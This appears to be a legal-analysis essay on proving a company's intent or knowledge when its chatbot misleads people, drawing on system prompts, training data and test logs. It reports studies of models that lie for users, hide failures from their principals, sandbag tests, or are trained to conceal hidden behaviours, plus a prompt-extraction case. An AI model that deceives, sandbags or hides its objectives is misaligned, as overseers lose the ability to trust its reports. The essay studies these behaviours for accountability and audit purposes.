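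Many prompts never exist as a single file, because software assembles them for each conversation. In KnownLieBench, software filled in a template with a policy, a goal and a list of tools, then added the customer's record and notes on earlier chats. It sent one more instruction if the agent had not finished in time. A broadband company could insert "do not offer a refund" only for customers on expensive plans. Its stored template would look harmless, so a claimant would need the logs or the rule that inserted the extra line.

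Users can sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its prompt, but the result is weaker evidence than the company's own copy. *Just Ask* (2026) compared a prompt its researchers extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast with the one published by xAI, Grok's developer. The two scored 0.89 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. The extraction reproduced the main principles and much of the structure, but a fraud claim may depend on exact wording, such as whether the prompt said "do not mention refunds" or "do not mention refunds unless the customer asks". The model may also invent part of the text, and an extraction does not identify who wrote the instruction or when. An extracted prompt is mainly useful for justifying a demand for the original.

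### Grok and the unauthorised employee

In February 2025, users found that the prompt for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that the instruction was genuine. He said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed it once users complained.

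This order to hide information was so specific that its immediate purpose is hardly in doubt. The dispute is over whose purpose it was. xAI's change log, its access settings and the employee's messages from that week could confirm Babuschkin's account or show that a manager had asked for the change. The instruction also fitted badly with Musk's description of Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", a kind of mismatch that the FTC's steering theory covers.

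For several hours in May 2025, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, which it said had bypassed its review process, and promised to publish its prompts. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* discusses this incident alongside the one in February.

The repetition matters legally. In February, xAI could say that it had not foreseen an employee changing Grok's politics alone. By May it had seen that happen, and Babuschkin had commented that "the system is working as it should". This makes it hard for xAI to claim that it didn't know of the risk, but doesn't prove that it wanted the second change, so a claimant would have a better case for recklessness than for intent. xAI's best defence would be evidence that it had tightened its controls after February and that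 the employee had deliberately bypassed them.

### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025, the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to Willison (2025), it runs to more than 200 pages and defines what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train Meta's chatbots. The rules allowed chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations and to generate false medical information. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, so the company could not blame a lone employee for them.

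Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Slashdot's *Meta's AI Rules Have Let Bots Hold 'Sensual' Chats With Kids* (2025) reports that after Reuters asked about it, the company removed the provisions on children and called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Several departments had signed off on the document, which makes a mistake by one drafter a less plausible explanation. But people who approve a 200-page document may not have read every example in it, so a lawyer's comment on the particular rule would be much better evidence of knowledge than a signature on the whole document.

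The medical rules are evidence that Meta tolerated false answers more than that it intended them. Reuters described one example in which a chatbot could tell someone that healing crystals are the usual treatment for advanced colon cancer. The drafters recognised that this was wrong but permitted it because no policy required accuracy. Probably nobody at Meta wanted patients to believe it, but anyone who read the example knew that the company would accept such an answer, which is close to the definition of recklessness.

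Meta also could not easily treat the problem as other people's speech, because the rules covered what its own product would write. Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025) reports that the Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek distinguished between a platform allowing users to post troubling content and producing it itself.

American federal courts generally don't allow a later fix as proof of fault, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs, but they allow it for some other purposes, such as contradicting a witness. A claimant is therefore better off relying mainly on the version that Meta deleted, or that xAI reversed, than on the fact that the company changed it.

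### The Raine family's argument from the Model Spec

Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They amended their complaint in San Francisco on 22 October to add an argument based on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published behaviour policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). The case is mainly about safety, but a claimant could make the same argument about a policy on honesty.

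*News Alert* (2025), the family's own summary, compares three versions:

- From 2022, OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm.
- In May 2024, five days before the launch of the GPT-4o model, OpenAI told ChatGPT to "not change or quit the conversation" and also not to encourage or enable self-harm.
- In February 2025, it told ChatGPT to "take care in risky situations" and try to prevent "imminent real-world harm".

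The family argues that OpenAI twice removed a protection to keep users engaged. TIME (2025) reports that the family's lawyers say this changes the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages.

Deleting a rule is better evidence of a choice than never having had one, because the company must have known about the alternative. But the versions alone don't show why OpenAI made the change. A flat refusal can leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to, and in the May 2024 text OpenAI also told ChatGPT to encourage people to seek help, including from crisis lines. OpenAI could have made that edit to increase engagement or to help people. The drafts and the staff's comments on them would be far better evidence of its reasons.

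In its summary, the family also describes the Model Spec as the source of the motivations behind everything ChatGPT does, which is too strong a claim about any behaviour policy. The family still has to connect the edits to the answers Raine received.

OpenAI first responded publicly in a blog post, saying that its newer GPT-5 model was less likely to flatter users or encourage emotional reliance, and promising stronger safeguards for long conversations (Fortune, 2025). In its court answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Raine had broken the terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. This defence is mostly about causation, so even if it succeeded, it would not explain the reason for the edits. The family has asked for a jury trial, and no ruling on the Model Spec argument appears to be public.

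According to TIME, the family will have to prove that OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them. The successive versions could help with this even if the family never proves that engagement was the motive, because OpenAI must have thought about self-harm when it rewrote its rules on the subject.

### The executive who asked ChatGPT

A Delaware court relied on a different kind of AI record in *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, decided on 16 March 2026. Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough revenue. In 2025, internal forecasts put the extra payment at $191.8 million in the main scenario. After a colleague warned him that dismissing the studio's leaders probably would not avoid the payment, Krafton's chief executive consulted ChatGPT.

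ChatGPT produced a strategy that included winning over the studio's fans, taking control of its publishing rights and preparing a legal defence. Krafton's chief executive shared the strategy with a colleague. The Delaware Courts opinion finds that Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations" over the next month. Krafton locked the studio out of its publishing platform and falsely told fans that the founders were considering an invitation to return to the game. It then dismissed the studio's leaders for planning to release the game too early. The court found that Krafton had no valid ground for the dismissals and reinstated the studio's chief executive.

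Baker Botts' *A Video Game Lawsuit* (2026) calls the chatbot exchanges central to the finding that Krafton's stated reasons were a pretext, though plenty of other evidence supported it. For example, when a colleague suggested that a takeover might be easier than a negotiated deal, the chief executive replied, "Set a date." Romanek also points out in *Yes, Your CEO's AI Prompts May Be Discoverable (and Can Be Problematic)* that the decision does not seem to create a new legal standard for AI records.

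The executive was asking ChatGPT for advice, so his messages were evidence of his plans, as a letter to a consultant would be. A system prompt instructs a machine on what to tell other people, so it is part of the conduct itself. The long passage that the court quoted was written by ChatGPT, and it became evidence of the executive's plans because he passed it on and his company acted on it. A claimant with a system prompt does not have to show separately that the company adopted the text, because the company has already put it into effect, but still has to find out who wrote or approved it.

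Chats like these could be most useful for explaining a system prompt that looks neutral. Suppose the broadband manager asked ChatGPT how to stop customers finding out about refunds, then forwarded the answer to the engineer, who wrote "maximise retention" the next day. Version B would then look a lot more like version A, even though its wording hadn't changed.

### Prompts that forbid lying

A company accused of deceit will point to any line in its system prompt that forbids lying. Such a line is easy to add, so it is evidence of innocence only if the company had reason to think it worked, and experiments suggest that such lines often don't work.

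*Trilemma* (2026) tested agents that had to choose between being honest, keeping a confidence and completing a task for an employee. One experiment added a paragraph telling the agents never to lie on the employee's behalf. Of 100 agents, using five models, 28 made false claims, compared with 30 without the paragraph. Another 38 misdirected the other party, compared with 34. The margin of error on the difference in false claims is about 13 percentage points, so the paragraph may have had a modest benefit that the experiment did not detect, but it clearly did not solve the problem. One agent in the study recognised that a claim was false and then concluded that "it's not a lie", which may be one way such instructions fail.

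Other results are mixed. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) reminded 18 models that lying is morally wrong while they played a simple guessing game, and eight of them deceived significantly less. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that hid their failures from the people they worked for, and found that prompts against this gave only limited reductions. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a strategy game misstated their next move in 65% of declarations when they had permission to lie and still did so in 44% when they didn't, though some may have changed their minds.

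The broadband company's test results would therefore matter more than the line itself. Suppose it adds "never lie to customers" to version B and tests it on 500 refund chats. If false denials fall from 12% to 1%, the company has good evidence that it tried to prevent deception and believed it had largely succeeded. If they fall only to 11% and the company launches anyway, the line is evidence that it knew about the problem. Without a test, the company would have to rely on the honest-belief defence from *Derry v Peek*.

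A company has a better defence if it removed the conflict between honesty and profit. Under the KnownLieBench accuracy prompt, which had no payout goal, every model with reported results made false claims in at most 2.1% of chats. The broadband company could keep its retention goal for discounts and answer every refund question with fixed text that its billing team had checked. This takes some effort and may lose the company customers, so a company that meant to deceive them would be much less likely to do it.

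### Disclosing prompts to federal buyers

Companies that sell language models to the US government may have to describe their prompts before any dispute begins. Executive Order 14319, from July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing any ideological judgments they have built in, for example by sharing the system prompt.

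In practice, vendors can choose whether to disclose the system prompt unless an agency asks for it. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's guidance to agencies, requires them to request a use policy, model documentation, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. For particular uses, agencies may also request system prompts, including prompts and fine-tuning that a vendor has added to another developer's model, so the guidance can cover deployers. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

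A contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires vendors to provide, on request, information "sufficient to describe" system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour. A summary might satisfy this requirement but could easily leave out the one sentence that matters. Vendors must also give advance notice of material changes to safety policies and content-moderation settings, among other things. The list does not name system prompts, so a vendor could argue that an edit like the one to Grok's prompt needed no notice.

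A prompt that a vendor disclosed before anyone complained is useful evidence of neutrality, because the vendor can't have written it for the lawsuit. It is weaker evidence about the vendor's consumer product, which may have a different prompt, and no evidence about bias that entered through training. If the vendor disclosed the prompt only to an agency, it hasn't told the public, so the disclosure would be a weak answer to an FTC complaint about steering.

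Disclosure also carries a risk for vendors. The Department of Energy clause makes compliance with the neutrality principles and the transparency duties a condition of payment. A vendor that knowingly misdescribes its prompt and then bills the government could face a claim under the False Claims Act, where the test under *SuperValu* is what the vendor actually believed. The main evidence would be the description and the logged prompt.

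## Fine-tuning data and reward records as evidence of purpose

A chatbot's system prompt is part of its input in every conversation, while its fine-tuning data affects it only through the changes that training made to its weights. This makes it harder to infer purpose from a training file than from a prompt. Some harmless-looking files make a model lie, and developers use some files full of lies to keep it honest.

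### How examples, ratings and scores change a model

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to give answers that resemble its training examples and the answers that raters preferred. Engineers can also train a model using reward scores. The model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training favours the answers that scored well.

A score usually matters only in comparison with other attempts. In a common method called group relative policy optimization, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a push up or down:

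push = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the broadband company's model answers a refund question eight times, and each answer scores 1 if a simulated customer stays and 0 if the customer leaves. Six truthful answers lose the customer and two false denials keep the customer. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each lie a weight of about +1.7 and each truthful answer a weight of about −0.6. Training with these weights makes the lies more likely, even though people wrote down only that keeping a customer is worth one point.

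The effect of training data on behaviour is also harder to test than the effect of a prompt. An expert can delete a sentence from a prompt and rerun the chatbot in minutes, but testing a training example requires retraining the model without it. A model can also learn more from an example than the answer it contains, such as what sort of assistant would give that answer.

### Harmless-looking data that makes a model lie

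In 2025, a team led by Jan Betley fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant answered coding questions with insecure code and never mentioned the security holes. The models then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The team called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was strongest in two of the models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, so the same training data can affect one model much more than another.

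Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same questions with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the questions so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset produced the broad misbehaviour. The team's explanation was that secretly giving someone flawed code suggests a malicious assistant, while supplying it on request does not.

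Two companies could therefore have identical files of answers but very different models. If a company hands over only the answers, a court's expert cannot tell which kind of model they would produce.

Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 models trained on the class control data behaved well when asked ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question was presented as material for a class. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%. The researchers also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt told it to format them like code.

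A model trained partly on dishonest chats about cancelled contracts might lie only in similar chats. This possibility weakens the defence that a chatbot passed a general honesty test. An expert could tell from the training data which situations to test.

Training data with no obvious flaw can produce misaligned models, just as insecure code can. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, did this by training on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, report that a business-skills dataset made a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, less honest. Anthropic left that training out of the next version.

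Ye and colleagues tested whether experts could predict such effects. They used an automated search to create 6,575 small datasets that each caused one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if it were the nineteenth century. Many read like ordinary training data. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read a sample named a behaviour that the data caused, compared with 50% expected from guessing. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86%. On the stricter test of naming the behaviour that each dataset was built to cause, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

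The search favoured datasets with surprising effects, so the results don't show how often ordinary data has such effects. The results do make it risky to infer from a bad outcome alone that whoever approved the data foresaw it. But a company that could have asked a model to predict the side effects and didn't may increasingly look careless.

### Traits that travel through numbers and scores

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a favourite animal, writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists picks up the trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the original experiments also used code and written reasoning, and that the student still picked up the trait after a filter removed 23% to 38% of the number-list data.

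Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that scores alone can pass a trait from a judge model to a student model. For example, they told a judge that it loved elephants and had it score a student's lists of numbers or invented words. The student never saw the word "elephant". They compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal, and found a clear effect in 17 of 48 set-ups. The effects were small. One changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and in several set-ups the animals that the student chose hardly changed.

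Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappears when engineers train the whole model instead of using LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that traits passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, but only two of the five tested did so strongly.

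A claimant who alleges that a company hid a lie in a list of numbers would need much more evidence than the list, as would a company that blames subliminal learning for an accident. Either would have to show that the model that wrote or scored the data had the trait in question. A company can easily make this possible by recording which model did the work and what its system prompt was.

### Training a model to sell

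The harmful behaviour in these experiments had little to do with the apparent subject of the training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a more familiar pressure, competition for customers. They had two small open models write sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products. Twenty simulated customers compared two pitches for each product, and they trained the model on the pitch the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with election statements and social media posts, and told the models to remain truthful.

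An AI judge then checked the models' messages about new products, candidates and news stories for false content. These are the results for the version with comments:

| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
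| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product listing never mentioned silicone. Nobody had told it to invent a material.

El and Zou's headline sales result is weaker than it sounds, because it pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from a different training method. The 14.0% is a relative increase for Llama, from 2.28% to 2.60%, and in two of the judge's three rounds of checking, the trained and untrained models both scored 2.54%. A repeat with customers described by age, income and similar facts found a clearer increase for Llama, from 2.44% to 3.58%, but no average change in election disinformation.

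The experiment is decent evidence that training for sales can make false claims somewhat more common, but it does little to show that a company that trains this way wants them. Llama's increase amounts to about 32 extra misleading pitches in every 10,000, which could matter under a consumer law that ignores intent but would barely help prove fraud. The company would have an ordinary motive for using such a model, since people whom El and Zou showed pairs of pitches preferred the trained Llama's 56.2% of the time.

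### Alarming data with a protective purpose

To make a model safer, Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example in a training set, though this would look terrible in a lawsuit.

The technique is called inoculation prompting. Suppose engineers want a model to learn to write in capital letters, but all their examples are also in Spanish. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards. The model then answered in English, often in capitals. They argue that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits. The "malicious" sentence worked the same way on insecure code, greatly reducing the broader misbehaviour.

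Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this technique on flattery. They trained a small model on maths chats in which the user was always right, which taught it to agree with users even when they were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training questions reduced this tendency. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective, so a company that used the technique would have good reason to test the instruction's exact wording.

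Some of the bad behaviour can also remain after inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues found that models inoculated with the "malicious" sentence still gave misaligned answers under some innocent system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". They note that Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models, so a court could well encounter such data in a real case.

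Researchers also train models to deceive so that others can practise detecting it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, then trained them not to admit it. Out of context, the training files would look like evidence that a company had deliberately built a deceptive model and trained it to conceal this.

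Starace and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market. They propose four levels of safeguards for deception research, ranging from ordinary documentation to notifying regulators and outside security audits. At the upper two levels, researchers would also have to develop ways to detect or counter the deception. The level depends on what the research could enable, not on what the researchers intend, so it would not itself prove an innocent purpose. The work on detection would be better evidence, since a company that wants to deceive its customers has little reason to do it.

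### The record that would settle the purpose

Suppose that the broadband company's training file contains thousands of chats that begin "Tell the customer that no refund exists". The line could be there to inoculate the model against dishonest chats, or to train version A of the refund chatbot. If 15% of deceitful firms and 10% of honest ones have such a file, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, which would raise the odds of intent from 1:9 to 1:6. These percentages are invented, but the file is weak evidence whenever honest firms have nearly as much reason as deceitful ones to create it.

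A second record could change the odds of intent. Suppose 60% of the honest firms with such a file, but only 3% of the deceitful ones, have a dated plan, written before training, that names false refund denials as the behaviour to suppress. Finding the plan would lower the odds to 1 to 120. If instead 40% of the deceitful firms and 2% of the honest ones kept the line in the live system prompt, finding it there would raise the odds to about 3.3 to 1.

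A company can write a plan to hide its real purpose, so its later conduct matters too. If its own tests showed that the inoculated chatbot still denied refunds, and it released the chatbot anyway, the plan would prove that the company had understood the problem. For research models, the most useful record is often a log of which data went into which product, because a deliberately deceptive model that never left the laboratory could not have misled a customer.

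### What access a court's expert needs

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether outsiders could find a model's hidden training objective. One team trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and trained it not to reveal this. Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, then tried to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without them failed. That team also couldn't examine the model's internal workings, so its failure doesn't show how much the data alone mattered.

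AuditBench better shows how much an investigator can discover without training data. An AI investigator questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many unfinished texts for the target model to continue. Tools that examined the model's internal workings generally helped less.

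Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. They trained the hardest models on example conversations, then explicitly penalised them for confessing. Across all the tools, the average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company could use the same methods to hide an objective.

One of the successes shows why the training data is valuable. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator rarely noticed. It then had the models write the user's side of the conversation, and they produced messages from users who mentioned working at Anthropic, because the training chats had contained such users. With this technique, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A court could get the same information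 by ordering the company to hand over the training chats, unless the company had deleted them.

Investigators can also wrongly flag models as deceptive. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK's AI Security Institute in which auditors tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. Two of the five models were sandbagging. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly and had flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. When they were allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer made the sandbagging models show their full ability, but it sometimes improved the others too.

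False accusations are a particular problem in court, because American federal judges consider a method's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. Newer methods have not solved this. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to find a hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it, but does not establish how often the method misses models that have the behaviour or flags models that don't. The method also requires examples of the suspected behaviour, and a level of access that an auditor may not have.

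An expert in the refund case would have an easier task than these auditors, because the customer's complaint already identifies the behaviour. The remaining questions are what caused it and what the company knew. They call for more than a login to the chatbot:

| Access | What the expert could find out |
|---|---|
| Training questions together with their answers | Whether the examples deny refunds, and in reply to what |
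| Reward settings and instructions to raters | What earned a higher score |
| Log of which data went into which model | Whether a suspect file reached the product |
| Copies of the model from before and after fine-tuning | Whether fine-tuning made false denials more common |
| Permission to train new copies | Whether the denials disappear without the suspect examples |

Training new copies of the model with and without the suspect examples would give the strongest evidence of causation. The expert should train several of each, because Ye and colleagues found that some side effects did not reappear when they repeated the training. This is affordable for a deployer's small fine-tuning run, but repeating a large developer's entire training would usually cost far more than the case is worth.

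### OpenAI's flattering update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

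The side effect was foreseeable. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and Wichers and colleagues, citing research from 2023, list excessive agreement among the known results of imperfect training signals. In its behaviour policy, the Model Spec, OpenAI had already told its models not to flatter users.

That policy makes it unlikely that OpenAI wanted the flattery, but it also shows that the company had thought about the risk. The reward record shows that OpenAI wanted users' approval, as almost every company does. To prove recklessness, a claimant would need evidence that someone recognised how the new signal could affect honesty and went ahead without a proper check. Some testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, so the decision to launch is better evidence of recklessness than the reward signal. The quick withdrawal counts in OpenAI's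 favour, at least on the question of purpose.

### Version C of the refund chatbot

In version C, the broadband company fine-tuned its chatbot on past support chats and gave higher rewards to the ones after which the customer stayed. Suppose it had 20,000 chats, and a human agent falsely denied a refund in 2% of them. Customers stayed after 80% of those chats and 50% of the others. If the engineers kept only the chats after which the customer stayed, 320 of the remaining 10,120, or about 3.2%, would contain a false denial. The selection would make false denials about 1.6 times as common in the data, even if no one had selected chats for containing them.

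The 3.2% figure doesn't show how often the finished chatbot will lie. The chatbot might copy the denials at about that rate, ignore them, or learn that denying refunds is a good way to keep customers and do it far more often. An expert would have to compare the chatbot before and after fine-tuning, then train new copies without the 320 chats. If the false denials largely disappeared in those copies, the chats caused them.

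The reward settings prove that the company wanted to keep customers, but a claim of intent based on them alone should probably fail. If nobody looked at what the successful chats contained, the company was careless. It may also have been reckless if its engineers knew about Opus 4.7 or the GPT-4o update, since both had shown that ordinary commercial training can make a model less honest.

If an analyst had reported that chats with refund denials kept the most customers, and the company still left those chats in the training data, that would be strong evidence that it knew what it was teaching the model. If the team then gave them extra weight, the training record would be almost as damaging as the written instruction in version A. The company's best defence would be a record that it had checked the refund chats against its billing data and removed the false ones, even though they had kept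 customers.

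## Evaluation logs and red-team reports as evidence of knowledge

Testers saw version D of the refund chatbot deny valid refunds, and the company launched it anyway. A claimant's best argument is therefore that the company knew the chatbot would mislead customers. Most of the evidence for this is in the company's evaluation logs and red-team reports.

### Four things a company may know

Someone who claims that a company "knew" its chatbot was unreliable may mean any of four things:

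| What the company knew | Example of a record | What it can help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Language models make mistakes | A notice on the chat page that answers may be wrong | Very little by itself |
| This model makes mistakes at a certain rate | A log in which 6% of all support answers were wrong | Negligence, if a careful company would have reduced the rate |
| It makes mistakes on this subject | A log of false refund denials | Recklessness, or the implied knowledge that can lead to FTC civil penalties |
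| This statement is false | A complaint that quotes the denial and the refund terms, received before the chatbot repeats the denial | Knowledge, as fraud and defamation law define it |

A clerk who knows the refund terms knows it is false to tell an eligible customer that no refund is available. A company cannot know in advance that a particular chatbot statement will be false unless the chatbot has written much the same thing before. Complaints are therefore the most likely way for the company to learn that a particular statement is false, while tests usually show only that the chatbot gets a subject wrong.

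Even a general error rate can prove that a company lied about its chatbot's accuracy. Suppose a marketing manager reads in an evaluation log that 6% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, then advertises the chatbot as 99% accurate. The log is direct evidence that the manager knew the advertisement was false, but much weaker evidence that anyone at the company knew the chatbot would give a particular customer a false answer about refunds.

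### What four failures in 200 tests prove

Suppose the testers in version D posed as 200 customers with valid refund claims and the chatbot refused four of them. The failure rate in the test was 2%, but 200 chats are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. If the true rate were below that range, a test of this size would very rarely produce four or more failures. If it were above the range, the test would very rarely produce four or fewer.

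If a million customers with valid claims use the chatbot each month, it will wrongly refuse roughly 5,000 to 50,000 of them. Anyone who had read the log and knew how many customers would use the chatbot could foresee thousands of false answers, though not which customers would receive them.

Whether the launch was reckless depends on more than the error rate. If the company could have prevented most of the errors by linking to its refund page, launching would be hard to defend. If its human staff wrongly refuse 3% of valid claims, the chatbot is an improvement, and a careful manager might well have launched it while working on a fix.

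The company may also know more about the chatbot's refusals than the 2% suggests. The middle estimate is 20,000 false refusals a month. If the chatbot also correctly refuses a million customers who have no right to a refund, only about 2% of its refusals are false. If it correctly refuses just 10,000, two-thirds are false. In the second case, a manager with these figures would know that any given refusal was probably wrong, which is close to knowing that a particular statement is false. Staff could also check all 30,000 refusals against the billing records, so the company would have little excuse for letting the false ones stand.

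An expert should ask how the testers chose the 200 chats. The testers might have asked 20 questions ten times each, and all four failures might have come from one question about cancelling in the first month. The interval would then be misleading because the chats would not be independent. The log would be weak evidence about refunds in general but strong evidence about first-month cancellations, which the chatbot would have got wrong four times out of ten.

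Even if a test finds no failures in 200 chats, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.8%, or 18,000 false refusals a month. The company could fairly argue from such a test that it honestly believed its chatbot was accurate, but it would not have shown that the belief was correct.

### Hostile prompts, old versions and unread reports

If a red team got its four false refusals by trying to confuse the chatbot, the 2% rate does not apply to ordinary customers. If one customer in 1,000 writes anything similar, the same result would imply about 20 false refusals a month, not 20,000. The report would still prove that the company knew the failure was possible, so it had a reason to test ordinary questions too. Ordinary customers might also write some of the prompts that look hostile in a report, such as an angry message insisting that they have already cancelled.

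An update could have removed a fault recorded in an older model's log or made it worse, so the log is mainly evidence that the company had a reason to run the same tests again. If the company did so and the new version passed, the old failures would be weak evidence against it. If it didn't rerun the tests, it was careless, and if someone dropped the refund questions to avoid finding out, that could be willful blindness.

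Sometimes testers do their job properly but no decision-maker reads their report. This is a good defence to a claim that requires actual knowledge, unless the court is willing to combine what different employees knew. The defence is poor where the law also covers what the company should have known. A claimant will look for signs that a decision-maker did read the report, such as a comment in the margin, a record of who opened the file or a sudden change to the launch plan.

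Automatic monitoring can also record a problem without any employee learning of it. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege that OpenAI's own systems tracked their son's decline but never stopped it. An automated warning that nobody saw is weak evidence of what a person knew, but a decision to ignore all such warnings would be much stronger evidence.

### Walters and general knowledge of error

In defamation cases, which concern false statements that damage someone's reputation, courts have looked closely at what a developer knew about its chatbot's falsehoods. In the United States, a private person usually has to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

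Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI over an answer ChatGPT gave the journalist Fred Riehl. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts that ChatGPT described a lawsuit as accusing Walters of embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl quickly realised the answer was wrong.

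A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after discovery but without a trial. She gave three independent reasons: the answer was not defamatory in context, Walters had not proved fault, and he could not recover damages.

Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it knew ChatGPT could make mistakes. The judge replied that a publisher is not negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, 2025). Otherwise, she reasoned, a developer would be liable for every error, no matter how hard it had worked to prevent them. Walters was also a public figure, so he needed clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), this required showing that OpenAI knew the statements were false or was aware that it was probably circulating false information. He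 could not prove actual malice because he had not even proved negligence.

The judge was right that general awareness of error should not be enough, because every developer has it and it cannot distinguish a careful company from a careless one. OpenAI's warnings to users would have proved that it knew about hallucinations, but they also helped its defense. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes the judge's reference to "robust and recurrent warnings".

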